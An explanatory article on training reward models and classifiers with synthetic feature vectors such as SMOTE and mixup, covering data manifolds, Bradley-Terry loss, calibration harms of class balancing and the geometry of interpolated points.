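# Synthetic feature vectors in reward model training: when they regularize and when they add label noise

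## What are off-manifold synthetic examples, and why would anyone train a reward model on them?

A synthetic feature vector is a training example that a researcher computes instead of collecting. Machine-learning models turn every input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers. A researcher can do arithmetic on the lists from two real inputs to get a third list, which usually matches no real input. The model needs a label to train on this third list, and the label comes from a rule because annotators have no input to look at.

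Researchers have trained classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) on synthetic examples since at least 2002, and some now train reward models on them. A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's answer, and developers use the scores to choose among answers or train the language model further. Computing a synthetic vector costs almost nothing, whereas collecting human judgments of answers is expensive. However, a computed vector can lie off-manifold, where no real input would fall, and the labeling rule may be wrong there.

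### Feature vectors and the data manifold

A feature vector is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an input internally. In a table of data, it is a row of measurements, and for language models it is usually called an embedding. One commercial embedding model that Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) examined in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* turns each text into 3,072 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

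Real inputs fill very little of such a space. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of face images, which occupy such a small part of the space of all possible images that choosing every pixel at random produces noise. The thin region where real examples lie is called the data manifold, and the manifold hypothesis is that most datasets have one. This is still a hypothesis, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) cites statistical tests in which raw token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each word fragment before any processing, did not behave like a manifold. The same paper does find low-dimensional structure in the later layers.

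Suppose that all real data points lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin in two dimensions. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both real, but their midpoint, (0, 0), is in the empty center. Each coordinate of the midpoint occurs among the real points, since (0, 1) has a first coordinate of 0 and (1, 0) has a second coordinate of 0, but no real point has both. The closer together two real points are, the closer their midpoint is to the circle. The midpoint of two points 10 degrees apart is 0.996 from the center, while the midpoint of two points 90 degrees apart is 0.71 from it.

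Language models contain something close to this ring. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle, in calendar order. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) overwrote Llama 3.1 8B's internal vector with points between two days, taken either from a curve through all seven days or from the straight line between the two. The model's prediction passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbors along the straight line. Near the line's midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day, so a vector halfway between two days did not act as a blend of them.

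The weekday vectors may not form a continuous ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, made similar changes near the start of the same network and found that its behavior barely changed close to a weekday but changed fast in between. After they subtracted the shift caused by surrounding words, the vectors from ordinary web text formed seven clusters, with the arcs between them mostly empty. Sentences that suggest two possible days ("usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday") gave points nearer the center, by 21 to 27 percent of the radius when the two days were equally likely. So the fitted curve can include off-manifold points and miss real ones some way inside it. Interpolating between embeddings therefore relies on a guess about their shape, which takes careful experiments to establish even for seven words.

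### Two recipes: SMOTE and mixup

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, came out of work on data in which one class is rare. In the mammography data that Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues used in *SMOTE* (2002, reposted 2011), 260 examples showed calcifications and 10,923 did not, and a classifier that never reported a calcification would have been right 97.68 percent of the time. Copying the rare examples helps little, because a decision tree then draws small, tight boxes around the copies. SMOTE makes new ones. It takes a rare example x_i, picks at random one of its five nearest neighbors within the rare class, x_j, and places a point somewhere on the line between them:

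x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

With x_i = (6, 4), x_j = (4, 3) and λ = 0.25, the new point is (5.5, 3.75). It gets the label that both parents share.

In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) counted 34,416 works that cite SMOTE, half of them outside computer science, but they also concluded that this kind of resampling damages a classifier's probabilities. The formula does not check what lies between the two parents. Chawla and colleagues encountered this problem in a simulation of a can being crushed. The task was to find the "very interesting" part of the can, but interpolation could produce points under its surface, which were not interesting. They used less SMOTE on that dataset.

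The second recipe, mixup, averages the labels as well as the inputs. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two examples at random from the whole training set, whatever their classes, and compute

x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j and ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j.

The mixing weight λ is the share of the first example. If (6, 4) from class A has the label (1, 0) and (2, 8) from class B has the label (0, 1), mixing them at λ = 0.75 gives the point (5, 5) with the label (0.75, 0.25). The weight comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. At α = 1, every weight is equally likely. When α is small, most weights are near 0 or 1, so most mixtures stay close to one of the original examples. As α approaches 0, mixup approaches ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues mixed raw inputs such as pixels, but the arithmetic works on any vector.

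SMOTE joins neighbors, so its points stay near the ring as long as the rare examples are not too far apart. Mixup joins points drawn at random, and the midpoint of such a pair lies on average only 0.64 from the center. But mixup assumes less about the label, because it labels a point between A and B as partly each. It still assumes that the label changes in proportion to the distance, and the label is wrong if the mixture lands among real examples of a third class, which researchers call manifold intrusion.

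### What a reward model learns, and what happens to its scores

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers train it on preference data, in which each prompt has two answers and a label marking the better one. The labels may come from annotators, domain experts or other AI models. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes such data as noisy and often dependent on AI judges.

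The usual training loss rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that A wins the comparison is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where the difference in rewards is called the margin. A margin of 2 gives the preferred response a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. A margin of 0 gives both responses a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. At a margin of −2, the model scores the rejected response higher, and the loss is 2.13. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, because the loss depends only on differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training a reward model is therefore logistic regression on reward differences, and calls the result "a proxy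 trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device."

Many reward models are entire language models whose last layer produces a score instead of a word. A design that needs less computation leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small network, called the scoring head, on its embeddings. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that takes 2,048 numbers as input and has fewer than 0.6 million parameters. Training it on 10,000 samples and evaluating it on 4,000 took 28 seconds on a CPU, compared with 4,755 seconds on a GPU for a reward model built from the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2B. In tests where a stronger reward model supplied the labels in place of annotators, the head performed about as well as the Gemma model on harmlessness data and worse on helpfulness data. It did comparatively well when labels were few or unreliable.

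The scoring head also makes synthetic vectors easy to use, because it accepts any 2,048 numbers as input, including a set that no text would ever produce. One can therefore average the embeddings of two answers and score the result, even though the written answers themselves can't be averaged.

Developers put the finished scores to two main uses. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, tested their reward models with n = 16; Sun and colleagues prepared 500 answers per prompt. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself (the policy, in the language of that field) so that its answers score higher. In the common version that Sun and van der Schaar (2025) set out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language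 Model Post-Training*, the reward model stays fixed while training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty, with adjustable strength β, for drifting away from π_ref, the model from which training started. Either way, the reward model is used to search for high-scoring answers. A classifier that is wrong about an unusual region of feature space may never receive an input from that region, but a search for high scores can lead there if the scores are mistakenly high.

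### Why preference data invite synthesis

Developers collect comparisons because, as Sun and van der Schaar note, people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. But *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) observes that the need for human annotators severely limits how many comparisons a project can collect. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that one human comparison costs about $1.30, a labor-only figure derived from the crowdworker bill for an older dataset. In the experiments of *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), reward models trained on carefully selected answer pairs still needed about 40,000 samples to match training on the complete dataset. At $1.30 each, that many human comparisons would cost $52,000.

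AI-made comparisons are far cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues paid between one and two cents per pair to have one language model write both answers and another judge them. Human judgment is therefore the scarce resource, and the cheap pairs did not fully replace it. They trained language models directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and got most of the benefit of AI-made pairs from the first few hundred dollars' worth. After that, performance leveled off or fell. They suspect that more pairs from the same generator and judge add less and less new information. On helpfulness, human comparisons were still improving the models at $13,000, and two of the three models ended up better with human comparisons than with AI-made ones.

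Synthesis in feature space requires no new text or judgments. Tao and colleagues perturb the embeddings of 1,000 real comparisons with a method named LENS, and report that it generates data 18 times faster than a text-based pipeline. Since a text pair costs only a cent or two, the source of the labels is a better reason to use synthesis in feature space than speed alone. A computed pair takes its label from the original annotation, which may be human, while an AI-made text pair is labeled by an AI judge. But the annotator compared two real answers and never saw the computed ones, so reusing the label assumes that the preference still holds for them.

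A reason other than price to train on synthetic examples is regularization, which means restraining a model from fitting its data too closely. A head with more than half a million parameters can fit 1,000 comparisons in many ways that agree on the data but differ elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues present mixup as a regularizer that pushes the model toward nearly linear behavior between training examples, which removes some of the wild swings it might otherwise show there.

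### Calibration and the assumed label

A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its probabilities are reliable. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, annotators prefer the first answer in about 80 percent of the pairs where the model gives that answer an 80 percent chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and observed frequency across bins of predictions grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its size. People hope synthetic examples will improve robustness as well as calibration. Robustness is how well a model performs on inputs unlike those it trained on.

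A synthetic example can affect all of these for better or worse, because its label is assumed and may be wrong. Suppose the embeddings of answers lie on the ring, and the only two answers in the data that annotators liked are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). These are then each other's nearest good neighbors, so SMOTE may well put a "good" answer in the center. If no real answer ever falls there, the point does little more than smooth the scores around it. But if the center holds a kind of answer that the annotators never saw and would have disliked, the point is hidden label noise. Rechecking the annotators' work would not uncover it, because the wrong label came from SMOTE's labeling rule.

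For a reward model, the first case can also turn into the second. Optimization changes which answers the language model writes, so a region that was empty when the reward model was trained may not stay empty. The question is therefore when a synthetic example restrains a reward model where data are missing, and when it teaches the model something false there. Most of the relevant experiments are on classifiers of tables and images, and it is unclear how far their results hold for comparisons between answers.

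## Does oversampling a rare class with synthetic points improve a classifier?

Synthetic vectors have been used longest on tabular data, where SMOTE adds computed examples of a rare class. SMOTE usually makes a classifier catch more of the rare cases, but it seldom makes a strong classifier better at telling rare cases from common ones, and it inflates the predicted probability of the rare class. Lowering the classifier's decision threshold also catches more rare cases, without changing the predicted probabilities.

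### Measures that depend on the threshold

Most classifiers produce a probability, and a separate rule turns it into a decision. The usual rule reports a case as rare when its probability of being rare is above a threshold of 0.5. The true positive rate (also called sensitivity or recall) is the share of rare cases that the classifier reports. The true negative rate, or specificity, is the share of common cases that it does not report. G-mean is the square root of the product of these two. Precision is the share of reported cases that are rare, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. All of these metrics change when the threshold changes.

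ROC-AUC and PR-AUC depend only on how the classifier ranks cases. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen rare case scores higher than a randomly chosen common one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. PR-AUC summarizes precision across all levels of recall, so it is sensitive to false alarms near the top of the ranking.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are rare, and a well-calibrated classifier ranks them with a ROC-AUC of 0.88. If the scores within each class follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold of 0.5 flags about 9 of the 50 rare cases and 5 of the 950 common ones. A threshold of 0.05 flags about 40 rare cases and 190 common ones. Lowering the threshold raises G-mean from 0.42 to 0.80 but barely changes F1, which goes from 0.28 to 0.29, because precision falls from 64 to 17 percent. ROC-AUC, PR-AUC and the Brier score stay the same because the model's scores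 have not changed.

### Benchmarks for and against SMOTE

The best evidence for SMOTE is a 2019 benchmark by György Kovács, which tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 imbalanced datasets with four learners (nearest neighbors, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a small neural network). Intharah and colleagues report from it that average ROC-AUC rose from 0.857 without oversampling to 0.900 with SMOTE for the support vector machine, and from 0.812 to 0.881 for the decision tree. On average, SMOTE beat no oversampling for every learner and every metric. The best of the more elaborate methods for each learner beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009. But Kovács did not include a strong ensemble learner or a tuned threshold.

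Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, trained seven classifiers on 73 datasets. SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC of a small neural network from 0.673 to 0.804 and that of a single decision tree from 0.790 to 0.808. It made little difference to XGBoost and CatBoost, which build many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost went from 0.876 to 0.880, a change within the variation between runs, and CatBoost went from 0.889 to 0.887. CatBoost trained without synthetic data also beat every weaker classifier trained with it.

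In Elor and Averbuch-Elor's experiments, the benefit of SMOTE depended on how they chose its settings, such as the number of neighbors and the number of points to add. When they picked the settings that scored best on the test data, as Kovács had done, SMOTE seemed to help all seven classifiers. When they picked the settings on separate validation data, the gain disappeared for XGBoost and CatBoost. Part of SMOTE's advantage in Kovács's benchmark may therefore come from choosing the settings on the test data.

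There is also a theoretical reason to expect no gain. Elor and Averbuch-Elor prove that, for independently drawn data, a model that predicts the true probabilities has the highest expected ROC-AUC. Ordinary training already optimizes for the true probabilities, however rare one class is. The model has few examples of a rare class to learn from, but SMOTE computes its new points from those same examples.

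Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, reached a similar result with random forests, which average many decision trees. They compared ten existing rebalancing methods and two of their own on 13 datasets, and leaving the data alone gave the best PR-AUC on 11 of them. They then removed rare examples until the rare class made up 20, 10 or 1 percent of the data, and found some cases in which rebalancing helped. Even on the six datasets where at least one method clearly beat doing nothing, SMOTE raised the average PR-AUC only from 0.388 to 0.391. One of their new methods, which draws points from a bell-shaped distribution fitted around each rare example and its neighbors, raised it to 0.409.

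Intharah and colleagues ran their own benchmark in November 2026, with six learners on 106 datasets, which gives 636 pairs of a dataset and a learner. The answer changes with the measure:

| Measure | Depends on the threshold | Pairs in which SMOTE beat no resampling |
|---|---|---|
| G-mean | yes | 83.5% |
| F1 | yes | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | no | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | no | 34.3% |

SMOTE also worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 pairs. The median gain was 0.056 in G-mean and zero in ROC-AUC.

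Two smaller parts of their work come closer to the conditions of a reward model. Embeddings have thousands of coordinates, whereas half of the datasets with a reported size in the SMOTE literature have nine or fewer. On five datasets with at least 100 features, SMOTE improved G-mean in 24 of 30 pairs but PR-AUC in only 9. They also tested TabPFN, a network pretrained on a very large number of artificial tables. Across 38 tasks, SMOTE lowered its ROC-AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032. Both tests still used tables of measurements, so neither result is direct evidence about text embeddings.

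Published studies make oversampling look more effective than it is. In 68 of 69 studies that proposed a new method, the researchers declared their own method the best overall. Intharah and colleagues examined the evaluations in 71 studies and found that in about half, the researchers chose settings using results on the evaluation data. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that in 37 percent of applied papers, researchers oversampled before splitting the data into training and test sets. A synthetic training point can then lie between a training example and a test example, which leaks information about the test example into training. More than 20 studies of preterm birth reported near-perfect predictions, but performance fell sharply when other researchers split the data before oversampling.

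### Why a moved threshold explains the pattern

Training on equal numbers of rare and common examples makes a classifier predict the rare class more readily. It catches more rare cases and raises more false alarms, just as it would with a lower threshold. G-mean rises whenever the true positive rate increases by a larger proportion than the true negative rate falls. Intharah and colleagues work out the case in which the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width. The threshold with the highest G-mean is then midway between the two class averages, which is where training on balanced data puts it. G-mean is also the most popular measure in this literature. Of the 71 studies, 41 used it and none measured calibration.

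If the moved threshold is the cause, moving it directly should work as well. Intharah and colleagues chose a threshold on the training data, without resampling, and it beat SMOTE in G-mean by a median of 0.039 with a random forest and 0.040 with gradient boosting (the family that includes XGBoost). Elor and Averbuch-Elor found that the two approaches worked about equally well when measured by F1. CatBoost scored 0.444 at a threshold of 0.5. SMOTE raised this to 0.529, random copying of rare examples to 0.525, and a tuned threshold without new data to 0.532.

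For some weak learners, oversampling helps more than tuning the threshold. The small neural network scored 0.188 at the default threshold, 0.303 with a tuned one and 0.411 with SMOTE, so oversampling improved how it ranked examples as well as its operating point.

### What balancing does to the probabilities

A moved threshold leaves the probabilities as they were, but balancing the training data changes them by an amount that one can calculate. Let π be the share of the rare class, and let f(x | rare) and f(x | common) be the densities of the two classes at the point x, meaning how thickly their examples lie there. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a case at x is rare:

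odds(x) = [π / (1 − π)] · [f(x | rare) / f(x | common)].

Copying rare examples at random, or discarding common ones at random, changes π but leaves both densities as they are. If the share goes from π to π′, the odds at every point grow by the same factor,

k = [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Balancing a 5 percent class to 50 percent changes the first bracket from 1/19 to 1, so k = 19. A patient with a true risk of 20 percent has odds of 0.25. The model trained on balanced data predicts odds of 19 × 0.25 = 4.75, or a risk of 4.75/5.75, about 83 percent. A true risk of 5 percent becomes 50 percent, so flagging every case above 0.5 after balancing is the same decision as flagging every case above 0.05 before it.

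Since the factor is known, one can divide it out. If p′ is the probability that the balanced model reports, the corrected probability is

p = p′ / (p′ + k(1 − p′)).

With p′ = 0.826 and k = 19, the corrected probability is 0.20. The correction subtracts the constant ln k, here 2.94, from the log odds, ln(p′/(1 − p′)). Intharah and colleagues credit Piccininni and colleagues (2024) with deriving the relation between the probabilities with and without random resampling, and a plug-in correction.

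### Measurements on clinical data

Medical researchers have tested this most carefully, because doctors act on the predicted risk itself. They summarize calibration with two numbers. The calibration intercept is the constant that must be added to the predicted log odds to make them right on average. It is ideally 0, and it is negative when the predicted risks are too high. The calibration slope is ideally 1, and it is below 1 when the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

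*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) simulated 24 scenarios with logistic regression. The event rate was 30, 10 or 1 percent, the training sets held 2,500 or 5,000 patients, and the models had between 3 and 24 predictors. Each scenario was repeated 2,000 times, and the models were tested on 100,000 new cases. Neither SMOTE, random oversampling nor random undersampling raised the median ROC-AUC in any scenario. Median calibration intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03 without balancing, but −4.5 or lower after balancing when the event rate was 1 percent.

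Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found the same in 3,369 women with an ovarian or nearby tumor, of whom 20 percent had a malignant one. Every model had a ROC-AUC of 0.79 to 0.80. At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary model without balancing detected 31 percent of the cancers and correctly cleared 96 percent of the other women. Balancing the data, or lowering the threshold to the cancer rate in the training data, brought both figures to roughly 70 to 78 percent. But the balanced models overestimated the risk so strongly that using them to select patients for treatment did more harm than good at thresholds of 0.3 and above, as measured by net benefit, a score that weighs correct treatments against unnecessary ones.

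The overestimation also occurs with algorithms other than logistic regression. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) trained six learning algorithms, including random forests and XGBoost, without a correction and with each of four methods for balancing the data. They compared the 30 resulting models in 18 simulated scenarios. In every scenario, the models without a correction had equal or better calibration, and the corrected models overestimated risk.

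In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested class balancing on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class balance of the training data. SMOTE lowered ROC-AUC by a median of 0.01, and the three balancing methods worsened the Brier score by medians of 0.029 to 0.080. ROC-AUC improved noticeably in one task, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where discarding common cases raised it from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

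Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature and found 14 studies that directly compared calibration with and without oversampling. Nine reported worse calibration with oversampling, four reported no harm, and one had mixed results.

The formula for k explains much of what these researchers measured. If balancing only shifts the odds, the calibration intercept should be close to −ln k. The table compares that prediction with the medians from van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, their tumor data, and Andersen and colleagues' XGBoost model for undiagnosed diabetes.

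| Data | Rare cases | Expected intercept (−ln k) | Measured after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Ovarian tumors | 19.2% | −1.44 | −1.50 (undersampling), −1.32 (SMOTE) |
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.27 (copying), −3.42 (undersampling), −1.81 (SMOTE) |

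### Why the correction is less reliable for SMOTE

Copying and discarding at random fit the expected values well in the table, and SMOTE fits worst in the last row. The derivation assumed that the density of the rare class stays the same. SMOTE replaces that density with another, g(x | rare), because its new points lie on lines between neighbors, and in general they do not follow the distribution of the real examples. The odds after SMOTE are

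k · odds(x) · [g(x | rare) / f(x | rare)].

The last factor varies across the feature space, so no single constant removes it. Where SMOTE makes the rare class twice as dense as it really is, a patient with a true risk of 20 percent gets an estimate of 33 percent even after the correction. The factor has a large influence because when SMOTE raises a class from 5 to 50 percent of the training data, 18 of every 19 rare examples are synthetic.

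In the diabetes data, the full correction would have added 3.18 to an intercept of −1.81, turning an overestimate into an underestimate. It may overshoot because a flexible model can partly learn to recognize the synthetic patients, for instance by in-between values that no real patient has. Those points would then have less effect on its predictions for real patients.

A safer fix is to estimate the constant from data instead of calculating it. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues kept each balanced model fixed and fitted only a new intercept on the original, unbalanced training data. This brought the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one scenario where undersampling left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without it to fit 24 predictors, and the model did not converge.

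Even an estimated constant cannot correct the slope, because adding the same amount to all log odds leaves the differences between patients unchanged. In the simulations, SMOTE pushed the slope below 1, most of all with rare events, small samples and many predictors. Andersen and colleagues also trained AutoGluon, a system that selects and combines models automatically, on their diabetes data. The effect there was more severe, with SMOTE reducing the slope from 0.98 to 0.17 and the ROC-AUC from 0.84 to 0.73. A slope of 0.17 means the real differences in log odds between patients were about a sixth as large as the predicted ones.

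The correction can fail for plain copying too. It is exact for the probabilities that training aims for, but a fitted model may not reach them. Copying rare examples moved AutoGluon's intercept only to −1.36, far from the expected −3.18, and lowered its slope to 0.62. This could happen if the model memorizes the repeated patients without raising its estimates for similar ones. Carriero and colleagues also fitted a new intercept on the same data they used for evaluation. This should favor the new intercept, but it still did not always restore calibration.

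### Where oversampling does help

The case for oversampling is strongest for weak classifiers. In Elor and Averbuch-Elor's experiments, the small neural network gained more from SMOTE than any other classifier. It was also the only one whose average log loss (the penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happened) fell after oversampling, but the loss varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance. A reward model's scoring head is also a small neural network, so SMOTE may help it even though it does not help CatBoost. But a better classifier is probably worth trying first, since SMOTE did not bring the weak classifiers up to the level of the strong ones.

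Oversampling also helps when nobody can change the threshold, as in an older system that outputs only yes or no. Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend balancing the data in that case. For strong classifiers, though, random copying did about as well as SMOTE and its variants, so the benefit came from the new class proportions, not the positions of the synthetic points. They also found gains in the uncommon case where a user already knows from similar data which SMOTE settings work well.

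When the rare class makes up only 1 percent of the data, SMOTE's effect depends on the dataset. In Sakho and colleagues' tests, it raised PR-AUC from 0.198 to 0.224 on a dataset of speech sounds but lowered it from 0.298 to 0.242 on a dataset about California. Their own method, which draws synthetic points from bell-shaped clouds, gave a higher PR-AUC than the original data on both.

Resampling may work better on tasks with three or more classes. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Liu and Luo, covering more than 40 methods and 57 datasets, in which resampling was more competitive with several classes than with two. Sakho and colleagues tried three multi-class datasets. A SMOTE variant that concentrates on the border between classes did best on one, their own method did best on another, and doing nothing about the imbalance was among the best choices on the third. The evidence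 is thin, since only 13 of the 37 SMOTE-type methods that Intharah and colleagues examined had ever been run on data with more than two classes.

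## Where do interpolated points fall in relation to real data?

Synthetic points do not follow the distribution of the real ones, so no constant fully corrects a classifier trained with SMOTE. How far the synthetic points fall from the real data depends mostly on how close together the real examples are. Suppose 100 rare examples lie at even intervals around a ring of radius 1. The five nearest neighbors of each example are within 11 degrees of it, and the midpoint between an example and the farthest of these neighbors is 0.996 from the center. With only 10 examples on the ring, the fifth neighbor is 108 degrees away, and the midpoint is 0.59 from the center. In both cases, all the synthetic points between two examples fall inside the ring.

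Sakho and colleagues prove that SMOTE's synthetic points always stay within the convex hull of the rare class's region, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains it. The points do not fill the hull, because each one lies on the line between two real examples. If the rare examples form three clusters at the corners of a triangle, points interpolated between clusters lie along the edges, and the middle stays empty.

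### With enough data, SMOTE copies its originals

Sakho and colleagues let the number of rare examples, n, grow while the number of neighbors, K, stays at the default of five. They first show that the distribution of SMOTE's synthetic points approaches that of the rare class, whatever its shape. Kamalov, Sulieman and Pedrycz (2026) also prove a convergence result in *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples*. Sakho and colleagues then explain why the distributions converge. As the examples become denser, the five nearest neighbors of each one move closer, and the line to any of them shrinks toward zero length. Each synthetic point therefore converges to the example it started from, so the synthetic points become near-copies that have the right distribution but add little to the originals.

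A synthetic point typically lies at a distance of order (K/n)^(1/d) from its starting example, where d is the number of features. The table gives this quantity for K = 5, without the constant factor.

| Features (d) | 500 rare examples | 50,000 rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2,048 | 0.998 | 0.996 |

Collecting a hundred times as much data cuts the distance to a tenth with two features but barely changes it with 2,048. The copying result therefore applies to tables with few columns and many rows. If a class really varied in 2,048 independent ways, no realistic dataset would come near the limit.

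Sakho and colleagues checked the result by drawing n points at random from a square and making 1,000 synthetic points from them. They measured the average distance from a synthetic point to the nearest original, and divided it by the same distance for fresh random points. The resulting score is near 1 when the synthetic points are as varied as new data and near 0 when they are copies. The score rose with n for every choice of K they tried except the fixed K = 5. In their experiments with random forests of fixed depth, default SMOTE also behaved like plain copying.

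In two dimensions, the mismatch between the synthetic and real distributions is mild at small sample sizes. Elreedy, Atiya and Kamalov (2023), in *A theoretical distribution analysis of synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE)*, derived the exact density of the synthetic points. They start from one example and one neighbor at distance r, with the synthetic point equally likely to fall anywhere on the line between them. The possible lines fan out from the starting example, so they are closest together near it and the density peaks there. Averaging over all starting examples gives the overall density. For a class spread evenly over a disk, with 30 or 50 examples, the overall density was close to the true one.

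### Why more neighbors do not solve the problem

Raising K makes the synthetic points more varied because they lie on longer lines, but longer lines also move more points away from the edge of the class's region. If the region is a ball, a synthetic point near the surface needs a parent at least as close to the surface. Few examples lie that close, and the other parent is usually farther in.

For a class that fills a ball of radius R, Sakho and colleagues prove that the synthetic density at a depth of less than ε below the surface is at most a constant times

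(n/K) · (ε/R)^(1/4).

The synthetic density therefore falls to zero at the surface, although the true density does not. The theorem guarantees this thinning in a layer whose relative thickness is of order (K/n)⁴. With 10,000 examples, raising K from 5 to 1,000 thickens that layer from about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁴. For 100 examples that fill a unit ball in three dimensions, with K = 5, the bound on the synthetic density drops below the true density only within about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the surface. The thinned layer may be much thicker than the theorem guarantees, so the bound is too loose to show whether the effect matters in practice.

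Sakho and colleagues also used cross-validation to choose K, testing values from a single neighbor up to 70 percent of the rare examples. On the six datasets where rebalancing had helped, this gave an average PR-AUC of 0.397, not reliably better than the 0.391 for default SMOTE. They found no formula for setting K from n. Elreedy and Atiya (2019), in *A Novel Distribution Analysis for SMOTE oversampling method in Handling Class Imbalance*, suggest a K of 4 to 6 as a compromise between near-copies and distorted points.

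### How averaging removes variance

Take one feature with mean μ and variance σ², and suppose that the two parents are independent draws. For a given mixing weight λ, the synthetic value (1 − λ)x_i + λx_j has mean μ and variance [(1 − λ)² + λ²]σ². The bracket equals 1 at either parent and 1/2 halfway between them. When λ is uniform between 0 and 1, λ averages 1/2 and λ² averages 1/3, which gives

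average of λ² + (1 − λ)² = 1 − 2(1/2) + 2(1/3) = 2/3.

A third of the variance is lost, while the mean stays the same.

SMOTE's parents are neighbors, and neighbors resemble each other. If their values have correlation ρ and equal variance, the bracket gains the term 2λ(1 − λ)ρ, which averages ρ/3. The loss is then

(1 − ρ)/3.

Close neighbors have nearly equal values, so ρ is near 1 and the loss is near zero. The loss approaches a third as ρ falls toward 0, which happens when the nearest neighbors are barely more similar than two random examples. Mixup chooses partners at random from all the training data instead of the rare class, so the calculation for independent parents applies directly. For λ drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, the loss is α/(2α + 1), which is 33 percent at α = 1 and 14 percent at α = 0.2.

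Elreedy and Atiya measured the loss of variance on three large real datasets by applying SMOTE to small random samples and comparing the total variance with that of the full data. With three features, SMOTE lost about 11 percent of the variance on each dataset. With all the features (14, 23 and 28), it lost 23 to 28 percent. On the credit card data, the loss rose from 10.7 percent with three features to 27.5 percent with all 28. By the formula above, these losses correspond to correlations between parents of 0.68 and 0.18. Increasing the number of rare examples from 50 to 500 reduced the loss on this dataset only slightly, from 31.9 to 26.5 percent. Raising K from 1 to 20 increased the loss from 25.3 to 29.8 percent.

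Elreedy and Atiya point out that letting λ exceed 1 could offset the contraction. For independent parents, drawing λ uniformly between 0 and 1.5 restores the variance exactly. But a third of the points then lie beyond the second parent, where the assumption that they share its label is weaker.

### What happens with thousands of features

In simulations, Blagus and Lusa (2013, *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*) found that a point and its chosen neighbor are practically independent when there are many features, but positively correlated when there are few. Interpolating between them therefore reduces variance by about a third in high dimensions.

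Because synthetic points have less variance than real ones, they lie closer to the class mean, where there are almost no real examples. Suppose a class has 2,048 independent, normally distributed features, each with variance 1. Almost every real example is between 43 and 47 from the class mean, since √2048 is about 45. Two random examples lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the mean, so their midpoint is only about 32 from it. The midpoint of two points 90 degrees apart on the ring falls inside the ring for the same reason.

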